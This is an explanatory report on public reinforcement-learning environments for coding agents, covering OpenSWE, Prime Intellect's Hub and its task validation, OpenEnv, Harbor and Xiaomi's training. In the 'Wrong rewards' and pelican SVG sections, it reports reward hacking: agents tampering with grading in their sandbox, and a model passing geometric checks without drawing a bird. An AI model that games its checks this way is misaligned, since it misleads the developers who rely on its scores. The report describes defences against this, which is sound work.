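In a more favorable human check, four doctoral students examined 100 Scale-SWE tasks and judged 94 valid. But when Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* reran the public Scale-SWE tasks in July 2026, only 17,202 of 20,181 passed its checks. Containers and tests can stop working when moved to another system, so a good audit by the original team doesn't guarantee that every task will run elsewhere.

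### Keeping one environment in five

Fu and colleagues had GLM-4.7 attempt every OpenSWE task four times to find the tasks worth training on. They kept successful trajectories only from tasks it solved once or twice, because tasks it never solved might be impossible and those it solved more often were probably too easy. This left about 9,000 environments and 13,000 trajectories. Sampling and curation cost about $576,000, including attempts at some 18,800 tasks from SWE-rebench, the predecessor of SWE-rebench V2.

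The filter is sensible but wasteful. If GLM-4.7 solves a task half the time, the chance of one or two successes in four attempts is 4/16 + 6/16, or 62.5%. The filter therefore discards more than a third of such tasks by chance, even though their difficulty is close to ideal. It also discards sound tasks that were too hard for GLM-4.7, and it can keep a faulty task that a rollout passed by luck.

It also measures difficulty only for GLM-4.7. Some of the 36,000 rejected tasks may suit a weaker model better than the 9,000 that remain, so a developer who wants them for reinforcement learning would have to sort the tasks again.

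### What OpenSWE cost

Fu and colleagues estimate that building the environments cost $891,000. GPU time accounts for $865,000 (97%), presumably because the agents needed GPUs to run DeepSeek-V3.2. CPU time for building the containers and running the tests cost $7,000, and storage, network traffic and hosting cost $19,000. The estimate excludes wages.

This comes to $19.66 per environment built, mostly for failed attempts. GPUs cost about $1.51 for each pull request the agents tried, but only one in 13 became an environment. SWE-rebench V2 spent far less on model calls, partly because its agent installed each project once, while OpenSWE's agents wrote a container recipe and a script for each pull request.

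With curation, the total rises to $1,467,000. Dividing by the 9,000 environments that survived gives $163 each:

($891,000 + $576,000) ÷ 9,000 ≈ $163

A small developer could hardly afford to pay this for thousands of environments, but only one group had to pay it. If 100 developers use the environments, the cost per developer falls to $1.63 per environment. If each of them repeated the project instead, they would spend almost $147 million in total. Economists call such a resource a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Each additional user also adds almost nothing to the total cost. Storage, network traffic and hosting during the build came to about 42 cents per environment, which suggests that holding a copy costs little.

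Using the environments can be expensive. GLM-4.7 made at least 256,000 attempts for the $576,000, so each cost at most about $2.25. At that price, eight rollouts on every OpenSWE task would cost around $815,000, nearly as much as building the collection. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, and developers would have no good reason to use every task.

### Better environments and more environments

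Fu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on the selected trajectories. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4% and the 72-billion-parameter model 66.0%. Both scored below GLM-4.7, the model they were trained to imitate, which scores 73.8% in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then among the best models, scores 80.0% in the same comparison. Imitation on public tasks therefore brought a mid-sized open model within about 18 points of a leading commercial system.

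They also trained the same models on the original SWE-rebench:

| Training tasks | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

Training on OpenSWE instead of SWE-rebench raised the smaller model's score by 12.2 points, but the larger model's by only 2.6. Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality and diversity of their environments. They may be right, but OpenSWE is also more than twice as large as the version of SWE-rebench they used, so the comparison can't separate quality from quantity. Adding SWE-rebench's thousands of environments to OpenSWE brought the smaller model no visible benefit. Its score fell by one point, or five tasks out of 500, which could easily be noise.

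Scores kept rising throughout training, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that more environments would help. But on a logarithmic curve, each doubling adds the same number of points. If environments follow the same pattern, the next small gain would require as many new environments as the whole project produced, and the gain after that would require twice that number.

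The models also improved at tasks unrelated to repositories. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the larger model's score rose from 60.4% to 72.6%. Fu and colleagues suggest that debugging teaches a model to plan in several steps. But they compared the trained model with a base model that had received no post-training, so other kinds of post-training might have produced much of the same gain.

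Yang and colleagues found that a model got worse when its training data contained many solutions to the same easy tasks, so they allowed at most three solutions per task. Jain and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model's performance leveled off at around 800 trajectories, while a 32-billion-parameter model continued to improve. A developer with only enough compute to train a small model may therefore need fewer environments than the largest collections offer.

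Zhao and colleagues made the clearest comparison by applying one training recipe to three collections. For each collection, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt the tasks, then trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the successful trajectories. The model scored 22.0% without this training, 54.6% with SWE-smith's 50,000 artificial bugs, 54.8% with SWE-Gym's 2,400 real issues, and 64.0% with Scale-SWE's real changes from thousands of projects. SWE-smith's artificial bugs gave no advantage over SWE-Gym's real issues despite being twenty times as numerous, while Scale-SWE's much wider range of real projects added about nine points.

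SWE-Gym's result also suggests that old public environments can remain useful as models improve. In 2024, a model trained on its tasks scored 20.6%. Two years later, a newer base model trained on trajectories from a stronger teacher scored 54.8% using the same 2,400 tasks from 11 projects.

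## Prime Intellect's Environments Hub

Each of these collections has its own harness, container conventions and grading scripts, so a developer who wants to train on several has to learn different software for each. On 27 August 2025 Prime Intellect, which later trained INTELLECT-3, opened an online catalogue where anyone can publish environments in one common format. In the launch announcement, *Environments Hub* (2025), the company said it was responding to startups that had begun to build environments and sell them exclusively to a few large closed labs. It argued that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed.

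Prime Intellect also stood to benefit, because it rents out the GPUs and sandboxes people need to use the environments, and it planned to train INTELLECT-3 on environments that users contributed.

### An environment in three files

The Hub stores each environment as a package for Python, the programming language most AI researchers use. Prime Intellect's *Verifiers* documents the free library that these packages rely on. A new environment starts as a folder with three files: the code, a list of the other software it needs, and a description. The code must contain a function called `load_environment`, which returns the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule as one object. Any training program that can call this function can use the environment, much as any program that could call `reset` and `step` could use Gym's.

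In alphabet-sort, an early environment, a model sorts people by first name and then works new names into the list over up to three turns. The environment draws the names at random, so it can produce far more tasks than a fixed list of questions. The score is the similarity between the model's list and the correct one, measured from 0 to 1 and raised to the fourth power. A similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.66, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.06.

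A developer installs the alphabet-sort environment by typing `prime env install primeintellect/alphabet-sort@0.1.5`, where 0.1.5 is the version number. According to Prime Intellect's documentation, when the owner uploads a change, the Hub adds a new version and keeps the old ones available. Two people who report scores on version 0.1.5 have therefore used the same scoring code, which Gym's version numbers were also meant to ensure.

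*Exploring Environments Hub* (2025), a walkthrough that an outside developer published eight days after the launch, shows how much work the Hub can save. The developer had once built a training task alone and ended up with a full code repository. Using the Hub's alphabet-sort environment, the developer needed only a short script to train a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two rented GPUs in about eight hours. The average reward rose from 0.403 to 0.578 in a test of 15 attempts, which is too few to rule out luck, but a larger test confirmed the improvement.

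Large training runs use the same packages. Senghaas and colleagues describe how the training program for INTELLECT-3 loads each environment by name, sends it a batch of tasks and gets back finished rollouts with their rewards. To train on many environments at once, the program merges them into one and labels every task so each rollout goes to the right scoring function.

### Bounties, residencies and growth

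To fill the catalogue, Prime Intellect offered bounties for particular environments and a residency that gave researchers compute, a stipend and help from its staff. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) lists bounties of $100 to $500 for simple jobs open to anyone, and $1,000 to more than $5,000 for harder ones that builders had to apply for. Anyone who rebuilt an established benchmark for one of these larger bounties had to reproduce the known scores of several models before being paid.

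One Prime Intellect posting, *SWE-Swiss*, offered $400 for packaging an existing set of coding tasks and $800 for a full pipeline that generates them. By comparison, OpenSWE's environments cost $891,000 to build. Bounties this small can pay for little beyond converting work that others have already funded.

The catalogue grew quickly. Prime Intellect published further counts in *Introducing Lab* (2026) and on its home page, *Own Your Intelligence*.

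| Date | Environments | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 400 | Over 80 reviewed; over 500 applications for the residency |
| February 2026 | Over 1,000 | Over 250 creators; over 100,000 downloads |
| Later in 2026 | Over 2,500 | – |

These figures measure uploads better than use. As of October 2025, the company had reviewed only about one environment in five. Downloads average about 100 per environment, but a few popular environments probably account for most of them, and a user who reinstalls a package on every new machine adds a download each time. The environments also vary greatly in size, and some are benchmarks meant only for testing.

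### A day spa with five levels of difficulty

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes a single Hub entry with 4,504 tasks in 1,040 invented domains. Agents running on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, wrote all the tasks.

In one domain, a day spa, the writing agent made a small database of therapists and services, tools for searching it and booking appointments, a customer's request, a reference solution and a function that checks the result. The check has to fail on the untouched database and pass after the reference solution. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini attempted the task 20 times, and the writing agent kept the task only if the success rate fell in a set range. It then wrote harder versions, with a budget, a larger database or misspelled instructions. In the hardest version, a pregnant customer wants a massage with soft pressure. GLM-5.1 usually fails by booking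 the "Prenatal Massage", which the database lists as medium pressure.

Across the whole collection, GPT-5-mini succeeds in 25% of attempts at the hardest level, which makes those tasks good training material for a model of its strength. GLM-5.1 succeeds in 79%, and its median success rate on these tasks is 98%. At that rate, all eight rollouts in a group pass 85% of the time (0.98⁸), and the model learns nothing from those groups. The company concedes that a strong model has little left to gain from the current tasks, so they are more useful to a developer with a weaker model.

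Early training results show modest gains. Prime Intellect trained a 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA to imitate GLM-5.1, using 4,417 of its recordings. The model's score on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, rose from 18.9% to 52.3%. On MCP-Atlas, which requires using several tools in sequence, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. NVIDIA's own post-trained version, which had orders of magnitude more data, scores 73.5% on BFCL and 45.5% on MCP-Atlas.

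### The July 2026 release

In July 2026 Prime Intellect released about 365,000 tasks accessible through one interface. It groups them into 23 tasksets, which are collections of tasks that share a format and a scoring method.

| Domain | Tasksets | Tasks | Largest taskset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 11 | About 198,000 | SWE-smith, 83,519 |
| Terminal | 4 | About 28,600 | TMax, 14,600 |
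| Search | 8 | About 137,600 | PaperSearchQA, 59,907 |

Almost all of these tasks were already public. Groups at universities and at companies such as Huawei, ByteDance and Nebius had built them, and Prime Intellect wrote the code that makes them work together. It kept each group's grading rules and standardised everything around them, so a developer can now switch from one taskset to another by changing a name in a command.

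Most of the search tasks provide only a question and a way of scoring the answer, usually a language model that compares it with a reference. The developer has to supply the search tool, and results from the live web change over time. The exception is BrowseComp-Plus, whose 830 questions come with a search tool and a fixed set of 100,195 documents, so two developers can run the same experiment. For developers who want complete software environments, the relevant count is the roughly 227,000 coding and terminal tasks.

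Each of those needs a container image, and Prime Intellect stores about 135,000 images next to its sandboxes. Developers could download many of them from Docker Hub, the usual public registry, but Docker Hub limits download rates, and a thousand simultaneous rollouts would hit the limit immediately.

### Separating the taskset from the harness

Under the original library, an environment's author packaged the tasks together with a harness. A developer who wanted to run the same tasks in a different harness had to rewrite the package. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, also from July 2026, splits an environment into three parts:

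- The taskset contains the tasks, any special tools they need and the scoring.
- The harness can be a bare call to the model or a complete coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex.
- The runtime is the place where the commands run. It can be the developer's own machine, a Docker container or a rented sandbox.

Developers can combine any taskset with any compatible harness and runtime. If 23 tasksets all work with four harnesses, developers get 92 combinations from 27 pieces of code. This variety matters for training because a model trained in only one harness may do worse in another.

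The main technical obstacle was that coding agents are built to work with a particular company's models. Codex, for example, sends requests in OpenAI's format, and Claude Code uses Anthropic's. The new library places a small server between the harness and the model to translate the requests and record every token for training. This lets a developer train an open-weight model inside an unmodified commercial harness.

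The new library's records are also much smaller because it saves each message once, whereas the old one saved the whole conversation again at every turn. For a rollout of 200 turns with 1,000 new tokens each, this reduces the record from about 20 million tokens to 200,000. When a harness summarizes a long history, the new library treats the parts before and after the summary as separate training examples, so a rollout can be longer than the model's context window.

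Prime Intellect has frozen the library's old code and intends to remove it, after which environments written for it will run only with an old copy of the library. The Hub held over 1,000 environments five months before the new version appeared. Their authors or someone else will have to convert them to run them with later versions, the same kind of upkeep that Gym's users faced.

### Validation and its losses

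Prime Intellect found that many of the public coding tasks did not work as published. Some containers were broken, some tests needed an internet connection, and some tasks counted as solved before the agent had done anything. The company therefore ran gold-patch validation, named after the "gold patch", or reference solution. Careful builders such as OpenSWE's team had already run this check on their own tasks.

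The process has five steps:

1. Set up the task, change nothing and run the tests. If they pass, drop the task.
2. Apply the reference solution in a fresh sandbox and run the tests. If they fail, retry up to ten times to distinguish tests that always fail from tests that fail now and then.
3. Repeat the whole run independently to catch tasks whose result varies.
4. Open the sandboxes of suspicious tasks and find out whether the setup or the grading is at fault.
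5. Publish the cleaned taskset together with a list of every task removed.

The checks don't require a language model, so they run in sandboxes without GPUs. The library includes the command that runs them, and a developer with little compute can repeat them on another system.

| Taskset | Before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
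| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |

The largest loss, 80% of the tasks in SWE-rebench V2, combines two kinds of removal. Prime Intellect first removed whole programming languages because their containers failed in large numbers, which may have discarded sound tasks along with bad ones. It then removed individual tasks whose reference solution did not pass reliably. The 80% is therefore not the share of tasks that were defective.

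Other copies of the same tasks suggest that many more are usable than Prime Intellect kept. The company also publishes an unfiltered copy of the collection by Badertdinov and colleagues, which lacks only three tasks, whose container images no longer exist. Another 68 tasks have images that fail to convert on the company's platform. Some of the remaining tasks may still be broken, because an image can exist but contain a faulty installation. But Harbor, a public registry with 204 datasets, lists a version from the OpenThoughts project with 18,341 tasks, almost three times as many as in Prime Intellect's filtered copy. That version's name, "patched-oracle", suggests that the project repaired reference solutions as well as discarding tasks.

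The tasks removed from Multi-SWE, which covers seven languages, are better evidence of defects because each one either failed with the reference solution or passed without any edit. In R2E-Gym, most of the 56 removed tasks come from two networking libraries whose tests depend on timing or a network connection.

The advertised total of 365,000 still counts SWE-rebench V2 and Multi-SWE at their full size. Counting the cleaned versions instead would reduce the software total from about 198,000 to about 170,000. The five cleaned tasksets in the table contain 34,554 tasks in total. The two largest software collections, SWE-smith and OpenSWE, are not among them, though their builders ran their own checks. Prime Intellect is still extending its validation to more tasksets.

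### Wrong rewards that remain

A task can pass every validation step and still reward the wrong thing. The agent works in the same sandbox where its work is later graded, so it may find a way to influence the score without fixing the bug. Prime Intellect has seen this happen in its own training runs. If the agent cheats successfully in one rollout from a group of eight and fails without cheating in the other seven, the trainer gives the successful rollout a signal of +0.875, the strongest any attempt in such a group can get.

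The company's integrations keep the tests and grading scripts out of the sandbox until the agent has finished, even where the original builders left them readable. This makes cheating harder but still possible, so the company plans to grade the work in a separate sandbox that the agent never touches.

Tests can also reject a correct fix, and validation can't catch this error either. Programmers write tests for their own solution, so the tests may require the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. Suppose five of eight rollouts fix the bug, but two of those five word the message differently. Only three pass, so the average reward is 0.375, and the two correct fixes that were rejected receive the same −0.375 as the three real failures.

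Prime Intellect is working on what it calls agentic judging, which presumably means that a model examines rejected fixes. This would add compute to every rollout the model reviews, and a judge that accepts unfamiliar solutions might also accept some wrong ones.

### Who has used the environments

Outside developers use the public tasks. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities and institutes, describes a 320-billion-parameter model released in November 2026. Its developers took seed tasks for coding from SWE-smith, SWE-rebench V2, OpenSWE, SWE-Lego and TMax, all of which are in Prime Intellect's release. But they cite the original projects and used their own training software, so their model is evidence that open tasks spread whether or not a hub hosts them.

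Other groups have used Prime Intellect's software. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a security agent trained with the company's free training program, prime-rl, and an environment connected through the verifiers library. The researchers wrote the environment themselves. The Hub also hosts FrontierSWE, a coding benchmark from another group.

At least one outside group has used the cleaned data. MoreThought's *DeepSWEGym2 Edu*, a public dataset of 53,649 coding examples, draws partly on the filtered version of SWE-rebench V2. The unfiltered copy had only 26 downloads in a month, but people can also get those tasks from the original builders.

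The company's best-known customers paid for more specialised work. The payments company Ramp trained a 35-billion-parameter model to find information in financial spreadsheets, and Prime Intellect reports that the model was 4% more accurate and 27% faster than Claude Opus 4.6. For NVIDIA, the two companies built 2,500 new office tasks. Training a Nemotron model on them for about 11 hours on 128 GPUs (roughly 1,400 GPU-hours) raised its score on the public part of the AutomationBench-AA benchmark from 34.0% to 57.7%.

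These results suggest that a short, focused training run can be worthwhile, but both depended on tasks designed for one purpose, so they provide little evidence about the free catalogue. Prime Intellect also reports more than 6,000 customers and $100 million in annualised revenue, but those figures provide little evidence about the catalogue either, because they cover all the company's services, including plain GPU rental.

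The evidence of adoption is thus strongest for the large coding collections and the software that runs them. For the 2,500 community environments, the evidence is mostly counts. Prime Intellect recorded over 3,000 training runs within a few weeks during the private test of its hosted training service. This shows considerable interest, but a run can be anything from a serious project to a first try at the alphabet-sort environment.

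### Depending on one company

Prime Intellect's tools are free, but it charges for the computing power to run them, through what SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a managed GPU cluster for customers' training environments. This can be a good deal for small developers because the hosted service keeps one copy of a base model on shared GPUs and trains only a small set of added parameters for each customer. Customers pay by the token instead of renting a whole cluster.

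Developers can also use the library without Prime Intellect's services, at least in principle. It runs tasks in Docker or on Modal, a competing sandbox service, and developers can replace the company's model service, the default for evaluations, with another. But Prime Intellect advises against local containers for large training runs, so developers who leave its services will need another sandbox supplier or a system like Orchard's for those runs.

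The container images are harder to replace. In the unfiltered copy of SWE-rebench V2, each task refers to an image on Docker Hub, a reference that works on Prime Intellect's platform, Docker and Modal. In the filtered version, each task refers to an image in Prime Intellect's own store. A developer who wants to run the 6,275 validated tasks elsewhere can probably match them to the original images by task number, but would have to rebuild any images that only Prime Intellect has built.

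A private copy of all 135,000 images would take up about 110 TiB if they matched the average size of SWE-rebench V2's containers. A developer who needs only a few thousand tasks could save just the images for those tasks, along with the matching versions of the taskset and the library, before training begins.

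## OpenEnv: a common interface for environments

OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face launched in October 2025, runs each environment as a separate server. Environments on Prime Intellect's Hub, by contrast, depend on a library that one company controls, and their code usually runs inside the developer's own Python program. Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) announced a draft specification for OpenEnv and a hub where anyone can share environments. The hub is on Hugging Face's website, the main public site for open-weight models.

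A program that uses an OpenEnv environment, called a client, connects to the server over a network and makes three kinds of call. `reset` starts an episode and `step` submits an action, as in Gym. `state` returns information about the episode, such as its identifier and the number of steps so far.

The author packs the server into a Docker container with all the software it needs, so users don't have to match its version of Python. Having to do so was one reason Gym environments were hard to keep running. The server can also run on a different machine from the model, so a developer can put hundreds of environments on cheap processors and keep the expensive GPUs for the model.

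### Giving Alice access to a calendar

Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, an imitation of Google Calendar with several users, private calendars and more than 25 tools. Turing is a company that sells training environments. In one task, the agent has to give Alice access to Bob's project calendar, which might go like this:

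1. The client calls `reset`. The server creates a database for this session, fills it with sample users and calendars, and returns the first observation.
2. The client calls `step` with a request for the list of tools, and the server returns their names and descriptions.
3. The model picks the tool `calendars_list`. The client sends this choice in another `step`, and the server returns the calendars, including `bob-development`, `bob-personal` and `bob-projects`.
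4. The model calls `acl_insert` to make the user `alice_manager` a writer on `bob-projects`. The server adds a row to the table of permissions.
5. A verifier searches that table for rows that make Alice a writer or owner of `bob-projects`. If it finds exactly one, the agent has succeeded.

As in Gym, the server returns a reward after every `step`. Each session has its own database, so a hundred agents can work at once without changing each other's calendars. This avoids the interference between agents that was a problem on WebArena's shared websites.

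The environment's developer decides what the reward is, and OpenEnv transmits it whether or not it is a good one. Rewards are easy to get wrong. Turing's sample reward function doesn't use the verifier. It gives 1 point for any tool call that works, with small bonuses and deductions, so an agent that lists the calendars 20 times and never helps Alice gets at least 20 points, while one that grants the access in two calls gets 2.3. Training on the sum of these rewards would teach the model to keep listing calendars. Turing offers the function only as a starting point, and developers can replace it.

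Turing also found that agents succeeded 89% of the time when the request gave the calendar's exact identifier and 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. Some agents used the first calendar that seemed to match, and others made up an identifier. Among 500 failed tool calls, 51% used the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as the role "admin" when the system only has "owner", and 23% used the wrong tool.

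The vaguer requests are also much better for training. If every task had these average success rates, all eight rollouts in a group would get the same result 39% of the time with exact identifiers and under 2% of the time with descriptions. Rewording the requests takes almost no work, and for the agents Turing tested it would make far more of the compute useful.

### Models and harnesses trained together

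OpenEnv's sponsors were also concerned that open developers combine a model from one company with a harness from another, often when nobody has trained the two together. Large labs train a model with the harness it will run in, so that the two work "like hand in glove", according to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026). OpenAI does this with Codex and Anthropic with Claude Code.

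The choice of harness can greatly affect how many tasks a model solves. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on SWE-bench Verified. On average, the versions solved 2.1% of the tasks in the Aider harness and 9.3% in OpenHands. Reinforcement learning on recordings from four harnesses added less than one point on average, and the researchers found no clear improvement in a fifth harness that the model hadn't trained in.

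That discouraging result came from training an initially weak model on a fixed set of recordings from only 183 tasks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports a much larger gain from reinforcement learning inside the harness where the model will be deployed. A 9-billion-parameter model went from 41.8% to 56.4% on the same test after training on about 6,000 examples.

*Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in four harnesses. Its score rose by 22.6 points in Codex, 6.2 in Pi, 4.8 in Claude Code and 0.6 in Qwen Code. Alibaba makes both Qwen and Qwen Code, so the model had probably already learned most of what it could from that harness. A developer with little compute should therefore try several harnesses before training, since switching requires no training and may improve the score more than a small training run.

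OpenEnv only partly closes this gap. Its environments can offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools, so a model can train with the same tools it will use later. But `reset` and `step` are designed for a client that controls the loop, and harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex run their own loops. Xu and colleagues argue that rewriting a harness to fit an environment interface is difficult and often loses information needed for training. Their software, Polar, leaves the harness unchanged and records its requests to the model, much as Prime Intellect's newer library does. In June 2026, Hugging Face still listed better harness support as future work.

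### From two companies to a foundation

It's hard to get competing companies to adopt an interface that one of them owns. In June 2026, OpenEnv came under a committee of nine organisations: Meta's PyTorch group, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Prime Intellect, Reflection, Unsloth, Modal, Mercor and Fleet AI. Several have a commercial interest in a common interface. For example, Modal and Prime Intellect rent out sandboxes, and Fleet AI sells environments. Microsoft and RadixArk joined the committee later.

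In October the project moved again, to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which is part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation and also looks after MCP. AAIF's technical committee approved OpenEnv on 6 October, and its *Agentic AI Foundation Announces Four New Projects* (2026) announced the move on 22 October. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*, quotes AAIF's technical head, Manik Surtani, who argued that a company in sole control of a project can reconsider with every release whether to keep it open.

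The foundation protects users from that, but Gym suffered from neglect, and neutral ownership doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix bugs. Park's Korean-language post *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026) lists the employers of the nine maintainers. Four work at Reflection and three at Hugging Face, so the project would struggle if those two companies lost interest.

The software is also still changing quickly. OpenEnv's documentation describes it as experimental and says the interface may change. Version 0.10.0 came out one week after version 0.9.0. Developers can avoid interface changes during a long training run by recording the exact version and staying on it.

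### A better score and no pelican

Hugging Face describes OpenEnv as "a protocol layer, not a reward framework". A shared protocol saves developers from writing new connection code for every pairing of environment and training program. The quality of the tasks and rewards still depends on whoever wrote them.

In OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment*, a model draws a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a text format that describes shapes by their coordinates. The model never receives an image of its drawing. Seven geometric checks score the drawing, for instance on whether it has two wheels of similar size at the same height. A vision model can also judge the picture, in which case its score counts for 65% of the total and the geometric checks for 35%.

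The maintainers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, for 80 steps each time, with the judge switched off. They then switched the judge back on and scored 24 new drawings from each trained model.

| Model | Geometry score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained (average of five tests) | 0.374 | 0.005 |
| Trained without the judge, first run | 0.619 | 0.008 |
| Trained without the judge, second run | 0.643 | 0.014 |
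| Trained with the judge | 0.321 | 0.002 |

The model learned to write valid SVG and to draw something like a bicycle, but it never learned to draw a bird. The reward didn't require one, because two equal circles with a bar between them and any blob on top pass all seven checks. OpenEnv's maintainers object to calling this subversion, since the model did exactly what they rewarded. It still fits the usual definition of reward hacking, which doesn't require intent.

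Adding the judge to the reward didn't help. The judge gave nearly all of the small model's drawings a zero, so its scores within a group usually didn't differ and gave the model nothing to learn from. The maintainers also blame the lower weight given to geometry. That explanation is doubtful for GRPO in its original form, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor, and a single run isn't enough to tell. Either way, the maintainers are right to advise developers to check how often the base model scores above zero before they pay for GPU time. The same judge gave a nonzero score to 138 of 139 drawings by leading models, so a reward that works for a large lab can be useless to a developer with a small model.

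Broken infrastructure can also corrupt the reward. AAIF's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes how Sergio Paniego, one of the maintainers, trained a model to paint watercolours with code. When the renderer timed out or the scoring service was down, the attempt received a zero, so a good painting could produce a negative training signal. Paniego changed the code to return no score in these cases and left those attempts out of the group. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a similar filter for coding agents.

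OpenEnv doesn't reduce the number of rollouts a model needs, so training takes about as much compute as before. It saves developers time, but only on part of the work. *How to turn a game into an RL environment* describes a team that used OpenEnv to train a 4-billion-parameter model to play GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street photograph was taken. The model beat one of OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 models. But the team still had to decide what the agent could do, what its tools could reveal and what to reward, and it got most of those decisions wrong at first.

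### Harbor's folders

Harbor, whose registry holds the repaired copy of SWE-rebench V2, takes a simpler approach. It comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as a folder that contains the instruction, a container definition, a test script and a reference solution. Harbor starts the container and lets a harness work in it until the harness finishes or runs out of time. The test script then writes a numerical reward to a text file.

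In the original Terminal-Bench format, the benchmark's own code converted the test output into a pass or a fail, so a task was of little use without that code. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* explains that each task now produces its own reward. Other software can therefore run the same task folders, and Meridian Labs' *Task Format* documents how to run them in Inspect, a separate program for evaluating models. The new format also keeps the tests apart from the container's build files. Task authors had sometimes accidentally copied the tests into the container, where an agent could read them.

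| | OpenEnv | Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Form of an environment | A running server | A folder of files |
| Control of the loop | The client, one `step` at a time | The harness |
| Reward | Can come after every action | Comes from a test script after the attempt, or after each stage of a longer task |
| Reference solution | The interface doesn't include one | Has its own folder |

Harbor's format suits bug-fixing and terminal work, where the agent mainly needs a command line and is judged by the result. Harbor already connects to Claude Code, Codex and many other harnesses. OpenEnv suits games and applications that respond to each action, and it lets environment authors reward progress along the way.

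Harbor's reference solution is another advantage, because anyone can use it for gold-patch validation. OpenEnv's `validate` command checks that an environment follows the interface, but not that its tasks can be solved. Hugging Face plans an automatic measure of environment quality.

Harbor was designed first for testing models, and training a model in someone else's harness requires additional software. Prime Intellect's newer library and Polar both translate between different companies' request formats, but Xu and colleagues point out that Harbor doesn't.

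Hugging Face intends OpenEnv to work with environments written for Harbor and for Prime Intellect's library, so developers don't have to choose one format for everything. For a small developer who mainly wants the public coding and terminal tasks, Harbor's folders are probably the better starting point, because they are easier to inspect and repair and will remain readable even if nobody maintains Harbor.

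## Agent training at large developers: DeepSeek, Xiaomi and bought environments

Shared formats make public tasks easier to use, but whether there are enough tasks of the right kinds depends on what the leading developers train on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many environments they use, what work these cover or how much compute they use for agent training. The best first-hand accounts come from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that release their models' parameters. For the closed labs, the main evidence is what they pay other companies to build environments.

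### Xiaomi's 320,000 tasks

Xiaomi, the phone maker, also trains open-weight models. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model for which the company prepared about 320,000 agent tasks.

About 90,000 of Xiaomi's tasks are real coding problems from GitHub. Xiaomi builds containers for them automatically, which succeeds 70% of the time across eight programming languages. Another 30,000 appear to be command-line tasks that Xiaomi adapted from questions on Stack Overflow and a related site. The coding harness provides only three tools (run a command, replace text in a file, finish) and doesn't prescribe a method. Xiaomi's cluster can run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

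The company generated the other 200,000 tasks itself. For each of the 150,000 search questions, it started from one person or thing, followed a chain of connected facts and obscured some of the details. Longer chains make harder questions, and the answer is known in advance. For the 50,000 general tasks, it invented applications whose tools depend on each other, so the model may need to use one tool's output as the next tool's input.

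Imitation training took Xiaomi's model to 67.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments then produced a specialist version that scored 74.2%. OpenSWE's larger model reached 66.0% by imitating solutions to public tasks, so most of Xiaomi's lead on this test came from reinforcement learning. However, the two projects used different base models, and Xiaomi's model imitated answers from the company's own specialists, which had probably already been trained with reinforcement learning.

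Training on the coding tasks also improved the model's results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, according to Xiao and colleagues' charts. This is encouraging for developers who rely on public environments, because many of those are about code. Xiaomi still trained separate specialists for coding, search and tool use, and then combined their skills in one model, rather than relying on transfer alone.

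The method for combining them is called on-policy distillation. The general model, or student, attempts a task. For every token it writes, the specialist in that domain works out how probable it would have considered the same token. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio:

signal = ln(specialist's probability ÷ student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist would have given it 0.6, the signal is ln 3, or about +1.1, and training makes the token more probable. If the specialist would have given it only 0.05, the signal is about −1.4. Every token gets its own signal, even when all eight rollouts in a group fail and GRPO would provide none.

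The combined model scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, just below the coding specialist, and slightly beat the best specialists in mathematics and tool use. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it improved only from 42.5% to 45.4%, while the specialist scored 51.7%. A small developer can use the same method with an open-weight model as the specialist, because anyone who runs such a model can read its probabilities.

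### How DeepSeek's agents write tasks

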